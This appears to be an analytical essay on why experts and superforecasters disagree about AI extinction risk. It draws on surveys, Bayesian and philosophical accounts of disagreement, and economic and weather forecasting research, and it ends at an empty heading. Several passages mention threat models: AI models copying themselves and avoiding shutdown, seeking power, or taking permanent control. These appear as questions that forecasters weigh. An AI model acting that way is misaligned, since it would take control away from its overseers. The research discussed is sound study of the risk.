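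Imagine a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time if someone has tampered with it and one-third of the time otherwise. One person puts the chance of tampering at 0.38% and another at 3%. Each head doubles both people's odds and each tail halves them. If someone has tampered with the coin, heads will typically be about 15 ahead after 45 flips, which raises their estimates to 99.2% and 99.9%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 8, but hardly any practical decision would depend on the difference.

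Forecasters of AI extinction can't run repeated trials, as they could with a coin. Their most direct evidence is that humanity has survived another year, which is very weak evidence. Compare the theory that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, or about 63% over a century, with the theory that it has none. Ten years of survival would reduce the odds of the first theory by only about a tenth. If the danger starts only when companies build machines much more capable than today's, survival up to that point is no evidence against it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests, and they disagree about how much it bears on extinction.

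Blackwell and Dubins also put no limit on how long agreement can take. People with sound judgment but little evidence could therefore disagree for decades, and a few months of discussion would do little to change that.

Forecasters should stay far apart if they reason well from scarce evidence, but they may also do so if their numbers are worthless. The continued disagreement in the tournament therefore gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. It counts more heavily against the idea that one camp had decisive evidence and only needed a chance to present it.

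### Whether to move towards someone who disagrees

Philosophers have debated how a reasonable person should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question, disagrees. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that if they have been right equally often in the past, both should become much less confident in their answers, a position known as the conciliatory view.

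Adam Elga defends a precise version of it, in which a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. Before the friends do the sum, each should think that if they disagree, they are equally likely to be right. Finding that they do disagree gives neither a reason to change that judgment. Otherwise, someone could treat every disagreement as evidence that they were the better judge, without checking any of the answers.

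Suppose a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% and an AI expert who puts it at 3% regard each other as peers. If they accept Elga's view, both should move to somewhere between the two estimates. Elga's principle does not determine the exact number for estimates like these. The simple average is 1.7%, and the midpoint in log-odds is 1.1%. If the superforecaster also gives equal weight to everyone else, and we assume that each of the 88 superforecasters and 32 AI experts holds their group's median estimate, the average in log-odds is only 0.7%. The experts would then have to change their estimates much more than the superforecasters would.

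If everyone adopted the group's average, the variance in the identity from the previous section would be zero, and each person's error would be the error of that average. The typical individual error would fall even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. Forecasters therefore have a practical reason to move toward the average, but the resulting agreement would not be a sign of better evidence.

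Elga makes an exception for disputes such as the one over abortion, in which opponents also disagree about many related moral and factual questions. Each side may then judge that the other gets most of those questions wrong, and so stop regarding its members as peers. The two camps on AI could do the same, because a follow-up to the tournament found that they differed in their broader view of how the world changes. But both sides, including whichever is mistaken, can use this exception to avoid revising their estimates.

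Thomas Kelly objects that equal weight makes the original evidence almost irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports 0.4%, and the superforecaster has judged it correctly but the expert has not. Equal weight still requires the same concession from both. On Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable estimate depends on both the original evidence and the evidence that other people's opinions provide. The superforecaster would then need to move only a little, and the expert a long way. If the evidence supported 3%, the superforecaster would be the one who needed to move a long way.

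Kelly's view explains why one camp may have been right to stay close to its original number, but it doesn't help either camp tell whether it was the one that was right, because a mistaken judgment can feel just like a correct one. Kelly also accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence. Members of a tournament team are not independent in this sense, since they have spent weeks reading each other's arguments.

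On both views, forecasters who regard the other side as peers should usually move at least somewhat towards it. The superforecasters' median instead fell slightly. Unless news or new arguments explain the fall, most superforecasters probably didn't regard the experts as peers on this question. Their track record gave them a reason not to, and the experts could likewise cite their knowledge of AI as a reason not to regard the superforecasters as peers.

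### New reasons or social pressure

When estimates do move after a discussion, people may have learned something or may just have wanted to fit in. Researchers developed the Delphi method partly to reduce this social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all three.

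The study offers no evidence that the experts moved closer together, because it reports their pooled answers on the severity of each risk without comparing the ranges between rounds. Even if the ranges had narrowed, it would be hard to say why, because the experts saw both charts of their colleagues' ratings and their comments between rounds, and either could have caused a change. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show some experts only the charts and others only the comments. The survey software also filled in each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

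The comments suggest that some experts felt little pressure to conform. One was surprised that more colleagues didn't consider the arts and recreation sector at very high risk from toxic content, and cited a news report about chatbots as evidence. Another dismissed some colleagues' explanation of bias in AI as "hand-waving". A third asked whether the group was estimating total harm or the extra harm compared with a world without AI. Discussion can clear up that kind of misunderstanding, but this would correct how experts understand the question rather than their views of the risk.

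The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over the probability of "catastrophic" harm, a level that includes far more than extinction. They disagreed more about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical frequencies, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would lead us to expect this pattern. The study concludes that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

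A Harvard event in March 2026 did change people's estimates. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. It compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

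How much people changed their views depended on how much they already knew about the subject. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

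Before the event, people's estimates did not differ significantly with how familiar they were with the subject. An hour of shared discussion created a gap, with those who knew more tending to give lower estimates than newcomers. The decline in the experts' estimates comes from only two people and could easily be chance, but the smaller changes among well-informed people fit Bayes' rule, because an argument is new evidence only the first time someone hears it. Many tournament participants already knew the main arguments, so we should expect them to have moved less than newcomers.

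Social pressure could produce a similar pattern, because newcomers have less reason to resist a confident speaker. The poll was anonymous, which reduces this pressure but may not remove it. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, but this could happen whether they had learned something or merely been persuaded. A second event with a sceptical speaker, and another poll a few weeks later, would help distinguish these explanations.

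The change at Harvard also looks larger than it would have in the tournament. The midpoint of the median range rose from 50% to 70%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. The same evidence would move a superforecaster from 0.38% to 0.9%. The Harvard poll would not have shown that shift, because its lowest answer was "under 5%".

### Closer timelines and the risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel offers a different test, because its members answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, while AI was advancing rapidly. They estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's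 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap halved because the superforecasters raised their estimates more than the experts did. Nine months of visible progress is a plausible reason, since both groups could see what new systems could do. But the panel had also published its earlier results, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts' known view. Individual answers moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the participants who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

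The two groups now also largely agree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The panel defined it as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The experts are quite uncertain about the date, giving a 25% chance that it will come by 2039 and a 25% chance that it will come after 2065. Combining the superforecasters' 80% with their median date implies that a typical superforecaster sees roughly a 40% chance of it by 2047. After the 2022 tournament, a different group of superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070, using a somewhat different definition.

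It is less clear whether the groups' estimates of the risk have come closer too. They nearly agree about smaller disasters, and the superforecasters gave the higher chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary includes the median expert's estimates but not the median superforecaster's. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, both below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. These lower figures may not mean that experts moved towards the superforecasters, because the new panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may have had lower estimates all along.

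The 2022 survey after the tournament is better evidence of whether agreeing on timelines would bring estimates closer together. When both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the AI experts' probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters', and the gap in percentage points was wider than without that assumption. The newer panel's estimates show how this can happen. The panel experts' odds of a catastrophe are about 5.4 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If a sceptic who gives 0.4% in the slow case applies the same multiplier, their estimate in the rapid case is 2.1%. The gap between the sceptic and the experts would then grow from 1.6 percentage points to almost 8, even though they agreed about how fast AI was advancing and how much that mattered.

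## Where the disagreement comes from

If most of the gap between experts' estimates would remain even if they agreed on the speed of AI progress, something else must explain it, and how far to trust the estimates depends on what that is. If experts misread questions or handle small probabilities badly, their answers contain less information than they seem to. If some experts know more than others, the better-informed answers deserve more weight. If experts know much the same things but start from different priors, there is too little evidence to override those priors, and no estimate is clearly the right one.

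### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers randomly assigned three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so comparing the answers also tests the effect of wording. The table combines the figures that Grace and colleagues report for each version.

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Gave at least 10% |
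|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |

The hundred-year limit lowered the mean by about two points, as a deadline should. Naming loss of control raised the mean by about three points, although it should not have raised it at all. In 2022, the median was also 5% without this wording and 10% with it, so the difference is probably not due to sampling. People often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer claim that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

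When asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%, compared with about 17% for the three direct questions combined. They had to assume that such machines will exist, which should raise the risk if it changes it at all. The format may explain the lower mean, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, leaving less for the worst one. The median was 5% here too, so the format mainly affected the high answers.

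Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. When respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, their combined forecast was 17 years. When others gave probabilities for fixed years, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116. Grace and her co-authors count such effects as evidence that even the group's average answers are not an accurate guide.

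### The smallest probabilities

The largest known effect of format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. People first gave a percentage, and the median for AI extinction was 2%. The researchers then made two changes. They showed people examples of odds, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to one in 15 million. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

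Grace and colleagues give two reasons to expect a smaller effect among AI researchers. The first is that researchers have more training with numbers than the public. The second is that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk, and so had the most practice with unlikely events, gave higher estimates than the others. The second reason is weak, since people may think a lot about AI risk because they already consider it high.

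A question format that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor makes all the estimates wrong without changing the ratios between their odds, so format can widen a gap only if it affects some people more than others. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions on the same platform, so format could explain their eightfold gap only if the two groups reacted to it differently. The difference would not have to be huge, since on the log-odds scale the gap is about a sixth of the drop in the public's estimate. If asking for percentages had inflated the experts' odds eightfold and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the format would account for the whole gap. That seems unlikely, but an experiment on both groups would be cheap and would show how seriously to take their lowest figures.

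### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects, and argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction specified no mechanism.

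The assumption that Dietterich disliked can't have inflated the headline figures. The three direct questions didn't include it, and the question that included it produced the lowest mean. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. That complaint is harder to answer, because the team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

Dietterich's refusal also points to a possible bias, because if sceptics tend to decline, the answers will make the field look more worried than it is. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

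The survey team tried to limit this problem by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, offering $50, and sending at least four reminders. Afterwards, the team used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not.

| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to average | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | same median risk as academics |
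| Women | 66% | fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | little difference by seniority |
| People educated in Asia | 84% | median risk of 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America |

Mitchell was partly right, since heavily cited researchers replied less often. But seniority made little difference to the answers, and the shortage of researchers educated in Asia would have lowered the estimates. Women were only about a tenth of the people contacted, so their absence could not have changed the totals much.

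This comparison covers people's backgrounds, but two researchers with the same job and number of citations can hold opposite opinions about AI. A better check is the median among respondents who had discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most, since they are unlikely to have replied out of concern about it. AI Impacts found that their median was also 5%. About 5% of people who started the survey did not finish, and few skipped a question. Even if everyone who quit or skipped had been among the least worried, the median would have stayed at 5%.

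Nobody can rule out bias from the 85% who never took part, but it would have to be large to overturn the result. Even if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about 31% of the field, compared with 47% of the survey's respondents.

Selective replies change how many high and low answers a survey collects, but they don't create the extreme views. They help explain why the median was 25% at a summit on existential security and 5% among AI researchers, though not why answers within a single sample ranged from 0% to more than 70%.

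### What researchers worry about most

In the University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. This at first seems to contradict the 5% median. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that public debate exaggerates how important such risks are to people in the field, and that surveys asking for probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views.

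Ananya Karanam, the team's main coder, sorted the answers into topics by hand. Her breakdown for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation covers 3,718 of them. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%. She counted the alignment and control of AI separately, at 4.0%, even though loss of control is one of the main ways people expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Together, the two topics account for at most 7.4% of the answers.

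Naming something as a main worry doesn't show how probable a person thinks it is. Someone who puts extinction at 10% may worry more about job losses that they consider certain, and someone who puts it at 0.1% may still worry about it most because everyone would die. Only 8.8% of respondents in the London survey named misinformation as their main worry, but in the 2023 survey 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 8.8% figure therefore doesn't show that the other 91% consider AI misinformation improbable. Similarly, 3% of researchers could name extinction as their main worry even if all of them put its probability at 5%.

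The London survey is good evidence of what most researchers want politicians to deal with first, but it gives no reason to replace 5% with a lower number. Its response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey. Karanam wrote that the answers were valuable as a picture of how researchers perceive risk, not for their predictive power.

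### Whether sceptics know less

Some people who worry about AI think that sceptics simply haven't studied the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how much AI experts know about safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through a fellowship on AI safety.

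The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and many of their answers were correlated. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two clusters "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

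He also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is central to many arguments for AI risk. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (the correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Another term was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought that we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

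Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of them make it their job. The safety researchers in his sample, about ten people, strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale. Academics averaged 3.3 and industry researchers 3.6. That gap could produce much of the correlation between familiarity and worry, even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else. The most worried respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

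If ignorance were the main cause, teaching people the arguments should raise their estimates. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts. One was a passage on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another, used as a control, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Respondents' views barely changed, and no text had a detectable effect. However, people can't learn much in under five minutes, and only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

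The newcomers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised their estimates the most, which gives some support to the ignorance explanation. But before the talk, familiarity with the arguments made no clear difference to people's estimates. If learning the arguments makes people worried, or if worry makes them study, the better informed should have started higher. The choice of audience may have hidden this pattern, since newcomers who attend a lecture about extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers.

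In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median risk of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that people who were already concerned may have thought about it more. Even if knowledge explained the whole difference, it would raise the typical estimate by less than a factor of two. When asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, both groups gave a median of 5%.

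The experts in the tournament all study dangers to humanity but differ in what they know about AI. Grace and colleagues list each group's median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. If technical knowledge of AI explained the difference between high and low estimates, the nuclear and biological specialists should have been closer to the superforecasters. Something all the experts shared seems to matter more, perhaps an interest in catastrophes or contact with the same intellectual community.

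### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

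For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

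| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

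The concerned group's odds fell from 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times, which is still a large gap. Argument caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics had also spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, so they can't have kept their estimates near 0.1% simply because they had never heard the case for concern.

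Part of the gap between these estimates and others comes from how they define the outcome. A future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive and prosperous would not count as a catastrophe here. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the results, wrote that his views were close to the concerned group's but that he considered extinction perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

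### Questions that might change their minds

The organisers asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. A good crux for one person can be useless to another. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether research on aligning AI would succeed, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Many familiar topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, had little bearing on either side's estimates.

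One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. The typical pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points and expected the answer to narrow that gap to 21.5 points, a reduction of only about 5%.

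A person's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one, which limits how much any single question can be expected to change it. Jhrosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning event will happen. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average is 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, which is about 1%. For at least half the participants, the most informative questions were only about as informative as this one. Even if the event happened, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below 20%. Jhrosenberg and colleagues point out that if a question could settle the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

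Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Giving weight to peers' views may be reasonable, since trusted colleagues usually change their minds for a reason, but it could also be conformity.

### The views behind the estimates

In the last row of the table, the two groups seem to agree, which is surprising after a gap of two orders of magnitude. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and thought there was a considerable chance that it would eventually go badly. The sceptics spread that chance over a thousand years, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. But the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and a severe, lasting drop in human well-being because of AI, so the two groups may have had different disasters in mind when they gave similar answers.

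The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered sudden extinction unlikely. They also thought that killing every human would remain difficult and that society would respond to the danger. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected any species that meets a more intelligent one to face a similar threat. They gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

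The two sides differ in their priors and in what they accept as evidence. Each starting point relies on real history, but nobody has a record of how often either correctly predicts the effects of a technology like AI. Careful reasoners can therefore hold either view. The sceptics also took small risks seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

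The project can't show how common either outlook is, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Most AI researchers give estimates between these extremes, and some may hold neither view of history. But Field's two clusters suggest that similar sets of beliefs exist among ordinary researchers.

### How much each cause explains

Wording explains very little of the spread in the 2023 survey. Researchers who received the same question still gave widely different answers, with a standard deviation of at least 22 percentage points for each of the three questions. Differences between the three questions' average answers account for about 0.6% of the total variance. Changing the format of the questions may affect the lowest estimates far more, but nobody has measured this in experts.

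Familiarity with safety research explains at most a modest share of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Part of that 5% must come from worried people choosing to study the subject. Field did not measure how much familiarity changes anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

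Expectations about the next few years also seem to explain little of the disagreement, since answering the METR question would close 5% of the gap. Answering several questions together might close more, but the answers would be related, so the effects can't simply be added up.

Differences over the long run explain more, though how much depends on the scale. The gap between the two groups was 20 percentage points on the question about 2100 and 10 on the question about the next thousand years. In log-odds, it was about 92% smaller on the second question. Disagreement about when AI will become powerful enough to do such harm probably explains much of this narrowing, but the second question's wider list of harms must explain some of it, and the project did not separate the two.

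Different priors remain the most plausible explanation for most of the remaining disagreement, mainly because the other causes are too small to explain it. What 22 people said about their reasoning also supports this. To measure the effect of priors directly, researchers would have to ask a large sample of experts what they believed before they saw particular pieces of evidence, and how much each piece changed their estimate.

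## What forecasting records can show

If experts disagree mainly because they start from different priors, studying their reasons will not reveal who is right. Forecasts with known outcomes might help, because they can show whether groups that disagree widely also tend to make large errors, and whether the most accurate forecasters give high or low estimates of AI extinction. If the most accurate forecasters clearly tended toward one or the other, critics could no longer say that there is no evidence beyond the forecasters' own judgment about whose estimate is right.

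### Disagreement and uncertainty in economics

Economists often use disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty, because most surveys collect only a single best guess from each person. But forecasters can agree with each other and still be very uncertain. For example, 50 forecasters might all expect 2% inflation next year, while each thinks anything from 0% to 4% is possible.

A few surveys ask each forecaster for a best guess of inflation or growth and also for the probability that it will fall in each of several ranges, which shows how unsure that person is. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, compared the two kinds of answer in an American survey. Forecasters generally disagreed more when they were more uncertain, but the spread of their best guesses tended to understate their uncertainty.

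This is unsurprising, because disagreement can be a small part of the uncertainty in a combined forecast. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey design and professional forecasters*, point out that if we average everyone's ranges into one forecast, its variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. If each forecaster's own standard deviation is 1 percentage point, and their means have a standard deviation of half a point, the total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and disagreement makes up only a fifth of it.

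In 2010, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng studied when disagreement among forecasters is a good guide to uncertainty. Disagreement leaves out uncertainty about future shocks that would throw off every forecast at once, such as a sudden jump in oil prices. Such shocks matter less in calm periods. According to Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, Lahiri and Sheng found a meaningful link between disagreement and uncertainty in the American data only when volatility was low.

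Rich and Tracy looked for the same link between disagreement and uncertainty among individual forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey, which gets about 50 replies a quarter. They found almost none, and concluded that disagreement is not a reliable proxy for uncertainty. Accuracy varied mostly by period, since some years were hard for everybody to forecast. After adjusting for this, they found that forecasters whose predictions were further from their colleagues' were less accurate.

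This last result counts against the most extreme estimates of AI extinction only if the other forecasters' estimates are roughly right. The economists could check whether their group was roughly right, but forecasters of extinction cannot.

Knüppel and Pavlova warn that a survey's format can affect how uncertain forecasters appear. In 2014 the American survey halved the width of the ranges for one inflation measure, from 1 percentage point to half a point. Forecasters had spread their probability over four ranges on average and should have needed eight to express the same uncertainty, but the average rose only to five, so their measured uncertainty fell sharply. Their uncertainty about two other inflation measures, whose ranges stayed the same, barely changed. The results of several earlier studies, including Lahiri and Sheng's, therefore depend partly on the questionnaire. Question format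 causes a similar problem in surveys about extinction.

The spread of forecasts gives some information about how uncertain an outcome is. In *Disagreement versus uncertainty*, Krueger and Nolte (2016) used changes in the spread of economists' forecasts over time to predict the range of likely outcomes. A model with a single parameter performed well, but they warned that more complicated models can easily fit accidental patterns.

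*Why do Forecasters Disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) found that economists disagree most about the distant future. Patton and Timmermann argue that this comes from different priors or different models of the economy, because private information is of little value at long horizons. The differences also persisted over time. The XPT's forecasters behaved much as economists do on their longest-range questions, although those questions usually look only a year or two ahead.

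### When low disagreement is no comfort

People can also agree because none of them knows much. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a "stale-consensus effect" in a mathematical model of people who receive information at different times. As the information they share gets older, they disagree less and become less certain. For example, if one person last checked the temperature yesterday and another the day before, they may give different forecasts for tomorrow. If both last checked months ago, they will give nearly the same forecast, the average for the season, with less certainty.

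A second mistake is possible when disagreement does predict error. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) examined 928 forecasts of returns on shares and other assets by a council of seven AI advisors on a platform he works for. He sorted the forecasts into four equal groups by how much the advisors disagreed, then compared the council's average forecast with the simplest rule, which predicts that the price will not change.

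| Disagreement among the advisors | Council's average error (points) | Error of the no-change rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second quarter | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The council's error doubled as disagreement rose, but so did the error of the no-change rule, which ignores the advisors. The pattern therefore does not prove that agreement signals a good forecast. The advisors disagreed most about assets with volatile prices, which are hard for anyone to predict. Once Ramdowar controlled for past volatility, he could detect no further link between disagreement and error. All seven advisors ran on versions of Google's Gemini, and the forecasts covered only four overlapping quarters, so other groups might behave differently.

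Experts probably disagree about AI extinction because the question is hard. That is a reason to expect large errors from everyone, including people who reject the experts' numbers and use their own.

### Spread and error in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have the best evidence on how the spread among forecasts relates to their error. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. The more the runs diverge, the less reliable the forecast should be.

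To check this, forecasters compare the spread of the runs with the error of their average over many days. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) defines the usual measure, the spread-skill ratio:

spread-skill ratio = √(average variance of the runs / average squared error of their mean)

The ratio should be 1 if the real weather is exchangeable with the runs, meaning that it behaves statistically like one more run. Suppose the runs on a given day vary around a central value with a variance of 4. If the weather comes from the same distribution, its squared distance from that centre also averages 4. (The mean of a small ensemble differs slightly from the centre, and forecasters correct for this.) If the forecasts have little bias, a ratio below 1 means that the runs are too close together, so the forecast looks more certain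 than it is.

According to *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts routinely checks how ensemble spread relates to forecast error, though researchers have studied this relation less for forecasts weeks or months ahead. When spread and error do not match, forecasters can adjust the ensemble using past outcomes. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) shows that such adjustments can produce a perfect match on average, but that the adjusted ensemble may no longer indicate which days are easy to forecast and which are hard.

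Even in a perfect ensemble, the spread gives little information about the error on a particular day. According to the *Spread skill correlation* entry in the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, spread estimates the expected error, and the actual error in a single case may be much larger or smaller. If the runs have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, their mean may still be almost exactly right, or off by 5 degrees. *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998) concludes that spread is probably most useful for predicting error when it is unusually large or small.

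### Why these results transfer poorly

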